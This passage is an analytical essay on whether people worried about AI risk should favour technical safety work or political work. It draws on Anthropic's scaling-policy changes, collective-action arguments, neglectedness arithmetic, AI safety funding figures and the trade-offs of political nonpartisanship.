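Defenders can find support in the same announcement. To meet its own rules, Anthropic built better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It put these safeguards into force in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, though no treaty or regulator required it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. At least at this level, one company could do the technical work alone, and some of the political work followed.

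Some of the harder safeguards pose technical problems that no company's engineers can solve by themselves. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, on preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. RAND's researchers judged that the report's strictest standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is impossible to meet at present and will likely require help from the national security community.

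Anthropic also found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Better measurement would have strengthened that case, which is a good argument for technical work. But slower releases would have improved measurement, and competition strongly affects how fast companies release models.

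Williams and Freund show that the change to Anthropic's policy was smaller than it first appears. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. A footnote in the older policy also let the company lower its protections if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones, and Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. The main change is that Anthropic now starts with weaker future protections and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started with strong ones and could weaken them if others fell short.

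They still regard the loss of the pledge as harmful, because an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments or rivals to act. They add that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation than it does. This is also a fair point about the division of labour, because a company that says the obstacle is political can't easily leave the politics to others.

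Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway, when Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that it would begin early training of its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

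The delay weakens any claim that competition leaves a developer no choice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped that day, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would treat a longer delay. Competition still seems to limit how long a company will wait. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies and six to twelve months generally separate American from Chinese models. Six weeks is shorter than either gap. In a passage reproduced in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

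### Good individual choices with a bad joint result

According to Anthropic, pausing alone would make the world less safe, although the world would be safer if every developer held to the stricter safeguards. Several years earlier, the philosopher Dietz (2019) put a puzzle with the same structure to effective altruists in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*. Two donors, here called Alice and Bob, can each give to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, or to a campaign to remove restrictions on immigration. Each cash donation lifts one person out of poverty. The campaign lifts millions out of poverty if both donors support it, but otherwise fails.

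| | Bob gives cash | Bob gives to the campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice gives cash | Two people escape poverty | One person escapes poverty |
| Alice gives to the campaign | One person escapes poverty | Millions escape poverty |

If either Alice or Bob gives cash, the other does the most good by giving cash too. Both can follow effective altruism's advice perfectly and still leave millions of people poor whom they could have helped.

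Dietz was answering the philosopher Brian Berkey, who had posed a dilemma for critics much like Chappell's. Dietz grants that individuals should back a reform only when that is the most effective thing they can do, but says effective altruists also need an account of what they should do as a group. The two don't conflict, because whenever a group achieves the best result it can, each member is also doing the best she can given what the others do. To reach that result, he recommends team reasoning, in which a person asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. A cautious team reasoner does her part only if she expects the others to do theirs.

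He says that whether effective altruists are actually in this trap is a difficult empirical question. He mentions that members of Giving What We Can had donated about $25 million, which they might have spent on the British referendum or the American election of 2016, both close votes. He also notes that Hillary Clinton lost after outspending Donald Trump by about $370 million.

The trap can catch specialists too. Suppose there are two copies of the engineer from the earlier example and no political scientist, and that political work is worth nothing until it reaches 6 units, enough to pass a law. Each engineer can produce at most 4 units of political work, so if only one switches to politics, success stays at 0. Neither therefore has a reason to stop doing technical work, even though nobody will use it. If between them they spent a year and a half on politics and half a year on engineering,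 they would produce 6 units of political work and 5 of technical work, and success would rise from 0 to 30.

Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, doubts that people who want to do the most good would stay in such a trap. If Alice misunderstands the situation, or thinks that Bob does, team reasoning won't help her, because she has no reason to expect him to do his part. If both understand it and each knows that the other does, she can expect him to choose the campaign and choose it herself on ordinary individual grounds. Broi follows the philosopher Katharine Browne in concluding that whatever makes team reasoning sensible also makes it unnecessary. Some decision theorists would object that Alice's expectation about Bob needs its own justification, and Broi admits that the underlying questions remain open.

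His practical reply is stronger. Dietz's donors must choose without talking to each other, but real donors can talk, and someone who wants to do the most good has an ordinary reason to contact others before she gives. Effective altruists do this at conferences and on forums. Real campaigns are also seldom all or nothing from a donor's point of view. She doesn't know how much money it would take to win, so she will think of her gift as slightly raising the chance of victory and expect many gifts to raise it roughly in proportion.

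That is a good answer to Dietz's example, and the two engineers could solve their problem with a phone call. Competing AI companies have a harder problem. The engineers want the same result, but each company may gain by continuing while the others stop, and can't easily check what the others are doing in private. Anthropic's conditional promises look a lot like cautious team reasoning, since it will do its part if it has strong evidence that the others are doing theirs. But Anthropic also warns that in many cases it won't have enough information to know. It thinks the best remedy is for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is good enough. The companies therefore need a political solution as well as communication.

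Broi's complaint that effective altruists overlook campaigns that work only at scale fits a variant of the same game. One gift to a safe charity achieves 0.6 and two achieve 1, while a large reform achieves 2 but only if it receives both gifts. Donors who look only for the best use of their own gift will notice the charity and miss the reform. Broi concedes that uncontroversial examples of such reforms are hard to find. Nobody knows in advance how much money a reform needs, so the expected benefit of each extra dollar might shrink even if the reform needs a lot.

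He adds that small successes can make a large reform harder. If a charity takes over a service that the state provides badly, the people most able to complain may stop pressing the state to improve it. A critic could say the same of voluntary safeguards at AI companies, which might make legislators feel they needn't act. The evidence from Anthropic's account mostly suggests the opposite, since legislators drew on the voluntary frameworks when they wrote their rules. But a law that makes companies publish a safety plan requires much less of them than one that could stop a release, and the voluntary plans may have made the weaker kind of law seem sufficient.

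### Whether anyone is doing the other half

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI at DeepMind and OpenAI, described the history of effective altruism and AI safety as three waves in a talk to effective altruists in Boston shortly before the 2024 American election. Until about 2013, people were mostly working out ideas. In the second wave they founded organisations and raised money. In the third, which includes the collapse of FTX and the release of ChatGPT, their actions began to affect governments and markets. Ngo thinks this third wave needs people who understand large social and political forces, and that both communities have been bad at understanding them. They think a great deal about the long-term future of AI but, in his view, much too little about the next twenty years of politics.

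He was worried about harm as well as missed opportunities. A failed start-up mostly hurts the people involved, but a movement that shapes national regulation can make things worse for everybody. His example was the environmental movement, which he blamed for causing climate change by obstructing nuclear power. He told the audience to take claims like this one at about 80% of their apparent strength, though even that seems too high for this claim. He then listed ways AI safety might go wrong, such as rules against open models that also hold back the study of how models work, or rules that leave a few people in control of AI.

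If Ngo is right, bad political work can be worse than none, and the engineer in the example was wrong to assume that political output is zero at worst. A specialist who leaves politics to others then also has to hope that they do it well.

Ngo offered his own political analysis. He said that technology is giving a few talented people enormous influence while bureaucracies keep growing. In his view, people who fear what a few individuals could do with AI want central control, while people who fear concentrated power want openness. He said he was speaking well outside his expertise and asked others to improve on his analysis. He later marked his claim about the number of government employees as incorrect. A reader also pointed out that population growth accounts for most of the gap between American and European economic growth, which Ngo had blamed on regulation.

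These mistakes are an argument for the division of labour. A machine-learning researcher who takes up political analysis will make beginners' errors, just as a political scientist would in an alignment laboratory, and it would be better to hire people who already know the subject. Ngo seems to accept this in part, because he compared the community to first responders, who do essential work but would do badly if they tried to do the whole job. He complains that too few people have come to do the rest.

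His evidence is an insider's impression, and he gave no count. McAleese's count doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't show how many policy staff study the forces Ngo has in mind.

Anthropic's statements in February 2026 are better evidence that the political half has lagged, because the company had built its plans around governments doing more. This means that alignment researchers who specialised because they believed others had the politics under control were too optimistic. It doesn't follow that they should have left their work to lobby, since most alignment researchers would probably have been poor lobbyists. In November Amodei was asking for a law under which regulators could block the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. If legislators pass and enforce a similar law, technical researchers will have a much better reason to leave politics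 to other people.

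## Neglectedness and the value of one more person or dollar

Anthropic's experience suggests that political work on AI safety has lagged behind technical work. Defenders of technical prioritization can accept this and still advise the next recruit to do technical work, because her decision should depend on how much she would add. Politics already absorbs enormous effort and few people can do alignment research, so one more engineer might achieve more than one more campaigner even if politics matters more overall. MacAskill made a similar point about doctors in rich countries. Whether the argument holds for AI depends on how much effort already goes into each kind of work, and on how much political effort achieves once opponents respond.

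### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The usual form of the calculation comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It splits the good that one more dollar would do into three factors:

- scale, the good done for each percentage point of the problem solved;
- tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources;
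- neglectedness, the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar represents.

Written out, the formula is:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose that solving a problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, that funders already spend $100 million a year on it, and that each 1% increase in spending solves another 0.1% of it. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it does 1 unit of good. If funders already spent $1 billion a year, the same $1 million would be a 0.1% increase and would do a tenth of a unit.

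This assumes that equal percentage increases in spending achieve equal progress, so each doubling of the budget does about as much as the previous one. 80,000 Hours thinks that is roughly right for most problems because people take the best opportunities first. Vaccinating children is extremely effective, for example, but governments and large foundations already pay for most of it, so a new donor has to look for something less effective. If returns diminish this way, then for equally tractable problems, the good an extra dollar does is proportional to the problem's importance divided by current spending.

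80,000 Hours adds that neglect is a good sign only when other people ignore a problem for bad reasons. AI safety plausibly meets this condition. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, from the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that firms have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety.

Some problems don't fit the assumption of diminishing returns. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticizing the framework, gives the example of a vaccine, which is worth little until someone finishes it. Alignment might be similar if any error in a very powerful system's aims would be disastrous. The last hour of work on such a problem may be worth as much as the first, and it hardly matters how many people have already worked on it. 80,000 Hours has a partial answer, since it counts a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to solving 10% of it.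 Early work then counts if it raises the chance of success, but it won't necessarily raise that chance more than later work does.

The essay's other complaint is that the formula adds no information because its intermediate terms cancel, leaving only "good done per extra dollar". Although the terms do cancel, separating them is still useful because people can look up current spending but not the good an extra dollar would do.

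### Where the boundary of the field falls

Here is the argument for technical work in numbers, all of them invented, with every kind of work equally tractable.

| Kind of work | Importance | Current spending | Importance ÷ spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical work on AI risk | 1 | 100 | 0.010 |
| Politics in general | 10 | 2,000 | 0.005 |
| Politics of AI risk only | 1 | 50 | 0.020 |

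A donor's money would do twice as much good in technical work as in politics in general, although politics is ten times as important. But most of the money given to politics in general would go on arguments about taxes, pensions and abortion, so a donor worried about AI would normally give to the politics of AI risk instead. Her money would do twice as much good there as in technical work.

The figure for politics in general is misleading because it averages the small, neglected politics of AI with everything else. The rest of politics has an importance of 9 and spending of 1,950, or about 0.0046 importance per unit of spending. The average would be the right figure for someone whose money is spread over all of politics, such as a donor to a political party.

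80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could make almost any problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. For example, malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health.

The ranking can change again one level down. Suppose that 40 of the 50 units spent on the politics of AI risk go to testing standards, with an importance of 0.3, and the other 10 go to studying why companies race and how to restrain them, with an importance of 0.7. Testing standards then score 0.0075, a little worse than technical work, and the study of racing scores 0.07, seven times better. A defender could reply by dividing up technical work in the same way and finding a neglected corner of it. Taken to the extreme, the method breaks down. For a problem nobody has ever worked on, current spending is zero, so the formula requires a division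 by zero and gives no usable answer, which is one of the objections in *Against neglectedness*. (80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that almost every problem gets at least $1 million.)

It seems best to measure neglectedness for the smallest category a donor can fund. Someone choosing between an alignment laboratory and an AI policy institute should then compare those two, regardless of the size of the national political system.

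McAleese counted 300 technical and 100 non-technical AI safety staff in 2022, and 600 and 500 in 2025. If the two kinds of work were equally important and equally tractable, one more non-technical person was worth roughly three times as much as one more technical person in 2022, and 1.2 times as much in 2025. The 2022 ratio is probably too high, because his count for that year likely has gaps. Even so, neglectedness alone has given no reason to prefer technical work within AI safety. Defenders need to argue separately that technical work is more important or more tractable, and they may be right about tractability.

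### Is technical safety work still neglected?

AI safety used to receive very little money. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total spending in 2017 at about $9 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, still described efforts to reduce the risks from AI as "profoundly underfunded" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*.

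Coefficient Giving's own budget has since grown quickly. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that, as of September 2026, it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It gave its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Twelve days after a first conversation, it also approved $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians.

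Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists the main philanthropic funders in the wider field. Its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are guesses and some money is counted twice when funders give to each other. The table doesn't separate technical work from policy. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so it understates spending on technical work in particular.

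If returns diminish as 80,000 Hours assumes, then with spending at about 200 times its 2017 level, an extra dollar does about a two-hundredth as much good as it did then, all else equal. On the group's scoring scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, AI safety would have dropped from about 8 to below 4. But other things have changed. Researchers can now experiment on systems unlike any they had in 2017, and groundwork can make later work more productive, as *Against neglectedness* points out. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years also have reason to think that work done now is worth more. The true fall in the value of an extra dollar is probably smaller, though very likely still large.

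Whether $1.85 billion is still a small sum depends on the comparison. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion, roughly 160 times as much, and spending on work against factory farming at under $100 million, so AI safety now gets at least 18 times as much as factory farming work. Coefficient's spending on biosecurity had passed $150 million by September 2026, and at that pace it would reach about a fifth of the AI total by the end of the year. A funder who cared only about neglectedness would now move money from AI to pandemics. To keep favouring AI, a funder has to believe that AI is a much larger or more tractable problem.

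People are scarcer than money. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is its main constraint. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend or invest tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, and most of that money depends on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects. Both claims come from recruitment appeals, and employers have a reason to describe a vacancy as important, but the claims are consistent with staff having grown much more slowly than money.

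Someone from 80,000 Hours suggested a way to handle this in reply to *Against neglectedness*: treat a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding times its talent. Suppose a field has 100 units of each, which gives 100 effective units, and then its funding rises to 400, which gives 200. One more person increases effective resources by about 0.5% in either case. One more unit of money added 0.5% before the rise and adds about 0.125% after it. On the framework's assumption that equal percentage increases are equally valuable, the flood of money has made each new dollar worth much less and hasn't changed the worth of a new person at all. (The commenter thought that money might even raise a new person's value, which is true if returns diminish more slowly.)

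It is therefore no longer safe to tell donors that technical AI safety is short of funds, though it is still reasonable to tell a talented researcher that she would add a lot. The field also needs more people to start new projects. In December 2025, Coefficient's staff listed gaps that no serious project was filling, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. These included technical work on the security of AI systems, and policy development, advice and advocacy in many important countries that the field had neglected. The staff attributed the gaps to a lack of promising applications, so more funding alone would not close either of these two.

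Funding for AI safety may grow, so anyone planning a career around neglectedness has to guess how neglected the work will be in five years. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, reports Nan Ransohoff's estimate that philanthropists could spend $37–100 billion a year across a broad range of causes, and models how much of it would reach AI safety after donors had turned their assets into cash and chosen among causes. If 5% of the lower figure reached AI safety, it would add $1.85 billion, as much as this year's expected total.

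### Opponents who cancel each other out

The comparison by head count assumes that political work achieves something. Some people doubt this because political opponents undo each other's efforts, while vaccine development faces no such opposition from nature.

The economist Robin Hanson turned the doubt into advice in Overcoming Bias' *Policy Tug-O-War*, a blog post that Econlib (2007) recommended to its readers. Hanson imagines a policy space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Public debate uses only a few of them, such as the levels of taxation and regulation. He cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that one dimension explains 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. On those few dimensions, large teams already pull in opposite directions. A newcomer will barely move the rope and has little reason to think she knows better than everyone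 else which way to pull.

Hanson recommends pulling the rope sideways, which means pushing for policy changes that the opposing sides aren't fighting over. Few people will bother to resist such changes, and since few have thought about them, an advocate has a better chance of finding an improvement. In tax policy, for instance, she could leave alone both total taxes and the share that the rich pay, and ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income.

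Hanson admits that such proposals have trouble winning support or attention, and that listeners who can't place a proposal on their own side may suspect its author of disloyalty. His advice also rules out some AI policies. A common format for reporting accidents would be a sideways pull, but a rule that stopped companies from training larger models would not, because their investors would oppose it. Someone who followed Hanson strictly would avoid most of the remedies that matter to the causes objection, since those take money or power from somebody.

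Scott Alexander applied a similar idea to effective altruism in his 2015 Slate Star Codex post *Beware Systemic Change*, written partly in reply to Srinivasan. He separates struggles against nature from struggles against other people. Everyone wants the sick to recover, and they stay sick because nobody has paid for their treatment, whereas the minimum wage stays where it is because many people oppose raising it.

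Alexander then presents a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Bob imagines effective altruists getting involved in the 2016 presidential election. Some raise $10 million for the Democrats and others raise the same amount for the Republicans. This leaves the balance between the parties unchanged and uses up $20 million that could have fed the hungry. Bob wants a general norm against spending on such conflicts. If both sides were equally likely to follow it, the balance between them still wouldn't change, and everyone would have more left for charity.

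Alice replies that effective altruists come from similar backgrounds and think alike, so most would give to the same side. Bob says they might all pick the wrong side half the time. Alice says they would study the evidence and act only where they were most confident. Bob compares this to picking stocks, where everybody else has done research too. He also brings up the educated progressives of the 1920s who admired the Soviet Union. His main warning is Engels, whom Srinivasan had used to show that effective altruism could fund radical change. In Bob's view, Engels's support for Marx led in the end to mass murder, and one donor like that outweighs hundreds of people making modest improvements.

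Alexander later added a note at the top of the post saying that, after reading the comments, he was no longer sure he agreed with this part, so the argument about the two campaigns is not his settled opinion. He still stood by the second part, about political causes putting off recruits, but said other considerations might outweigh it.

The example has a serious weakness, because the $20 million is wasted only if one considers both gifts together. Once the Republican donors have given, the Democratic donors can turn a $10 million deficit into a tie, which may be worth as much to them as turning a tie into a lead. Bob's norm would save money only if both sides kept to it. The defence of technical work is about what one person adds given what others are doing, so a defender can't fairly judge the engineer by her marginal contribution and the campaigner by the combined effect of all campaigns.

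Opponents' reactions can reduce a campaigner's marginal value. If every dollar she spends leads them to spend another 50 cents, half her effect disappears. In the table above, the politics of AI risk scored twice as high as technical work, so it would still come out ahead as long as opponents added less than 50 cents for each dollar. The chance of being wrong also reduces her value. If a mistaken reform does as much harm as a good one does good, a campaigner who is right 75% of the time achieves only half as much as one who is always right. With both discounts, technical work comes out ahead by two to one. Nobody seems to have measured either number for AI policy, so these calculations mainly show what defenders of technical prioritization would need to establish.

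Bob's comparison with the stock market is also weaker for AI than for elections. The market is hard to beat because so many people study share prices. Far fewer people have studied how governments should oversee AI training, so a careful newcomer has a much better chance of noticing something others have missed.

### Are people happy to let others work on AI risk?

Alexander classed AI risk as a struggle against nature. Some people think it's silly, he wrote, but "they're happy to let other people work on them if those people want". That was plausible in 2015, when very few people worked in the field and they asked nothing of anyone else.

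Few people still seem to be trying to stop technical research, and companies that build AI even help pay for it. Manifund lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the British government's AI Security Institute. Manifund also expects the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, although in June the foundation said only that it was finalising just over $130 million. Critics who raise the distraction objection complain about where money and attention go, which is different from trying to stop the research.

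Political work is different because it faces opposition. Manifund's summary of the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's longest-standing donors, includes speed limits for AI, veto committees and off-switches. Many companies would rather not be bound by such measures. Supporters and opponents of AI regulation now spend heavily on American elections.

The field itself does not regard all its projects as harmless. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn donates, set up a panel of outside organisations to advise on proposed grants whose good and bad effects were seriously disputed. It asked them to review 30 to 35 proposals.

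Alexander's example of the Koch brothers, in the same post, is a better guide than his remark about AI. He observed that the brothers, American industrialists who fought climate laws, would not object if a private donor paid for scrubbers on every smokestack, because their objection was to laws and public spending. AI companies are in a similar position with alignment research, which costs them little when someone else pays. The lack of opposition may therefore be a reason to fund such research, but it is weak evidence that companies will accept the results when using them would delay a product.

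### The deciding builder

Even when nobody opposes it, political work can seem pointless because one person's share of it is so small. Freiman illustrates this with a lake where one more fence-builder changes nothing, because there are either enough builders already or too few even with her help.

Freiman uses the lake example to answer the philosopher Brian Leiter, who had asked whether people would be better off if all of Peter Singer's followers gave their money, time and effort to radical political and economic reform. Leiter complained that counting only each person's marginal contribution "guarantees that the existing socio-economic system will remain untouched". Freiman takes him to mean that each of us should do whatever would be best if everyone did it, and replies that what a person ought to do often depends on what others will actually do. Someone who works on the fence alone will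 leave it unfinished while several children drown. Freiman adds that we would starve if everyone became a neurosurgeon instead of a farmer, but that this is no reason not to become a neurosurgeon.

He also draws on a 2018 paper by Berkey, whose dilemma Dietz had tried to answer. Berkey argued that individuals often can't be confident that enough others will join a collective effort to justify putting much of their own time or money into it. Even if an anti-capitalist revolution would be good, he wrote, joining it is a poor use of anyone's energy while there are too few revolutionaries to give it more than an infinitesimal chance of success.

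Freiman's argument is a good answer to someone thinking of joining a hopeless cause alone, but a weaker answer to Leiter, who also suggests in the passage Freiman quotes that people spend their time and money helping others to organise. An organiser changes the number of builders, which Freiman treats as fixed.

Freiman's two cases also leave out a third, in which the fence needs exactly one more person. Suppose the fence would save 200 children and a lifeguard would save 3. Building is then better if the volunteer's chance of being that person is above 3 in 200, or 1.5%.

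That chance depends on how well she can predict how many others will build. If the fence needs 50 people and any number of other builders from 0 to 99 is equally likely, there is a 1% chance that exactly 49 will come, so she can expect to save 2 children by building and should be a lifeguard. If she knows the town well enough to narrow the range to between 30 and 69, the chance is 2.5%, and she can expect to save 5. A larger project doesn't necessarily change the expected number. With ten times as many possible turnouts the chance falls to 0.25%, but if the fence would also save ten times as many children, she can still expect to save 5.

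Freiman accepts this kind of reasoning in places. He grants in a footnote that someone might have good reason to join a revolution close to its tipping point if she has strong grounds to think it will do good, but he says such situations are rare. His pledge scheme for donors also relies on the growing chance that one more gift will complete the total. He and other philosophers disagree about whether voting in a swing state passes the same test. So the dispute is over how often political work is likely enough to be decisive, and the lake example can't settle that because Freiman stipulates the answer.

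Many projects don't have a threshold. Suppose that 100 builders are sure to finish the fence in 10 days, and that 20 children a day drown until they do. One more builder shortens the work by about a tenth of a day and saves about 2 children, even though the fence would be finished without her. If more than 30 children were drowning each day, she would save more by building than the 3 she could save as a lifeguard. Much AI policy is like this, since an extra adviser may bring a law into force a month earlier or get one more company covered by it.

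Berkey's test is also easier to pass for AI rules than for a revolution. Some legislators already require safety frameworks, so the chance of further laws is clearly more than infinitesimal, though a binding international halt is much less likely. An alignment researcher can't count on saving anyone either. If the lifeguard had only a one-in-three chance of saving the 3 children, the volunteer should build the fence once her chance of being decisive passed 0.5%.

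Freiman himself recommends political action. He thinks effective altruists should press for more public spending on pandemic prevention, because COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, preparedness is underfunded, and policymakers have clear steps they could take. He expects little opposition, since voters won't notice if a government that spends more than $6 trillion a year spends slightly more on this. Hanson would call this pulling the rope sideways, because few people would pull against it. It is also preventive work, and Freiman recommends it largely because so few people are doing it.

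## Nonpartisanship and its costs

Freiman's pandemic spending offends neither American party, and many defenders of technical prioritization would not take up political causes much more partisan than that. They accept that somebody has to deal with governments, but want researchers and their funders to stay out of party politics. Some people worried about AI did not stay out in 2025 and 2026, when they put tens of millions of dollars into races for Congress.

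### Four things people call nonpartisanship

Suppose a small group wants a binding law under which no company could train a very powerful AI system until independent examiners had accepted its safety plan. Its staff take the same draft to a Democratic senator and a Republican one. Someone who asks whether the group is nonpartisan could mean any of four things:

- Does it endorse a party? No. It supports neither senator at the next election.
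- Does it take positions on unrelated issues? No. The Democrat would like a kind word about trade unions and the Republican would like one about border control, and the staff politely decline both.
- Is it neutral between values? No. The draft puts protection from a possible disaster above speed, profit and the freedom of companies to build what they like. A senator who cares most about free enterprise could understand the risk perfectly and still vote against it.
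- Does it avoid politics? Obviously not. It is asking the state to force companies to do something they would rather not do.

So the group can truthfully call itself nonpartisan even though its whole purpose is political. American charity law makes a similar distinction, allowing charities limited lobbying but forbidding them to support or oppose candidates.

Lobbying both parties on AI has some chance of success. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) described a bipartisan consensus that Congress needs to set more rules for the technology, though efforts to pass a federal law had stalled. But a company that funds both parties without endorsing either may still be pursuing its own interests as hard as it can. Paul Jorgensen, a campaign-finance researcher, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI groups were trying to expand their reach within both parties to spread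 a uniform pro-AI message.

Both sides tend to confuse endorsing no party with doing work that is free of contested values. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the research is free of such values, and defenders don't answer that doubt by showing that researchers endorse no party. Critics who find contested values in the research also haven't shown that researchers should pick a party.

### Arguments for staying out

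The phrase "politics is the mind-killer" comes from the title of a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky that compares political debate to war, with arguments as the soldiers. Once people have chosen a side, they feel they must defend every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because conceding a point seems like betrayal. An engineer who has spent a year campaigning for one party's AI bill may find it hard to admit that a test the bill requires doesn't work, and her usefulness depends in large part on admitting such things.

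This is plausible, but Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary story for it and no experiments. His advice was also narrower than the slogan suggests. He advised against using examples from current politics to teach reasoning, but he still called politics an important subject to reason about. He now campaigns for an international agreement against superintelligence, so he clearly doesn't think people worried about AI should avoid politics.

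In the Slate Star Codex dialogue between Alice and Bob, the worry about judgement becomes a worry about harm. Bob says that Engels did almost everything right by effective altruism's own standards. He identified the most influential thinker of his time and made possible work that led to revolutions in a dozen countries, which is why Bob finds the mass murder that followed so alarming. Bob also suspects that people with scientific training favour the side whose benefits are easier to count and overlook harms that are hard to count, such as lost social trust. He sees little humility in his own circle, where friends who favour open borders share jokes about how stupid and bigoted their opponents are.

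The Engels example proves less than Bob thinks. He chose perhaps the worst outcome that anyone could attribute to a political donor. Starting instead with the donors who paid for campaigns against slavery would lead to the opposite lesson. It is also debatable how much blame a patron deserves for what governments did decades after his death. Still, a gift to a political movement can do far more good or far more harm than a malaria net.

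Engels's mistake, if it was one, came from trusting a theory of history, not from party loyalty. Endorsing no party gives little protection against that kind of error, because a nonpartisan group with a mistaken theory of AI could still write a harmful law that both parties vote for.

A more practical argument for nonpartisanship is that it preserves access, since experts whom both parties trust can keep advising the government when power changes hands. How much this helps depends on how laws pass. Suppose a neutral group has a 30% chance of persuading either party, while a group allied with one party has a 60% chance with that party and a 10% chance with the other. If the parties take turns in power and the governing party can pass a law alone, the allied group succeeds 35% of the time on average and the neutral group 30%. If a law needs both parties, and they decide independently, the allied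 group succeeds 6% of the time and the neutral group 9%.

The numbers in the example are invented, but American federal law usually resembles the case where both parties must agree, because most bills need votes from 60 of the 100 senators. Opponents of a law have an easier task, since they need only enough allies to block it. Good relations with both parties are therefore worth more to people who want a binding AI law than to companies that would be content without one.

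Political spending also raises a question of fairness. *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (Lechterman 2020) responds to critics who tell effective altruists to give up charity and work for political reform. Lechterman agrees that charity can leave bad institutions in place and even weaken the pressure to repair them. But he warns that when relatively rich people put more money into advocacy, they can drown out poorer people, who have the same right to influence their government. He adds that a method built on measurement will probably favour superficial policy changes over the deeper ones the critics want.

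Unequal influence is a good reason for donors to be careful, and it applies more strongly to a $10 million advertising campaign than to an engineer's salary, because the advertisements are meant to change how other people vote. It is a weaker reason to abstain, because rich people with fewer scruples will go on spending, and influence will become more unequal if everyone who worries about it withdraws. Lechterman himself rejects as a myth the idea that affluent people can meet their duties to strangers without serious political analysis.

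### What silence about parties can cost

Some effective altruists think the norm of nonpartisanship has left their own community badly informed about the American government, which probably affects their causes more than any other single actor. In their account, people talk about politics in private, but prominent members say almost nothing in public, so newcomers conclude that the subject doesn't matter much. Funders who want to look neutral avoid projects that would have to name politicians, so few people do the research. Those who do keep it to themselves, so nobody else can correct it or build on it. They say the government cuts of 2025, which they consider perhaps the biggest event in global health this decade, took most of the community by surprise.

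If this is right, the norm makes the causes objection harder to answer. Nobody can explain why a government lets companies take risks with AI without discussing who governs, who advises them and who pays for their campaigns. But most of the damage comes from silence about politics, which a group can end without endorsing anyone. Those who make this complaint accept that most of the community should stay out of party politics. They want a few members to speak openly, including committed Democrats and Republicans who each make the case for safety within their own party.

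One drawback of neutrality is harder to avoid. Campaign work is a common route into government jobs, so people who stay neutral will seldom be involved when a new administration chooses its AI advisers.

Neutrality can also help whoever already holds power. Suppose both parties ignore the group's draft law, one because of its donors and the other because it is busy. If the group describes them in the same terms, the party that sold its vote escapes blame. A company that gains from having no law needs nothing more. Srinivasan's complaint that effective altruists try to understand power only to align themselves with it has some force here, but less against a group that names the companies and publishes how each senator voted, which it can do without endorsing candidates. A nonpartisan group is still tempted to ask only for what both parties already find comfortable, which rarely includes remedies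 that take money or power from someone.

Neutrality is hardest to defend when one party's policy makes disaster more likely. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, notes that American states have led on AI regulation for three years, while President Donald Trump has pushed for a federal framework that would override state laws he calls cumbersome. Researchers who conclude that such a framework raises the risk should say so, even if it sounds like campaigning. Staying silent to look impartial would withhold the finding their readers most need.

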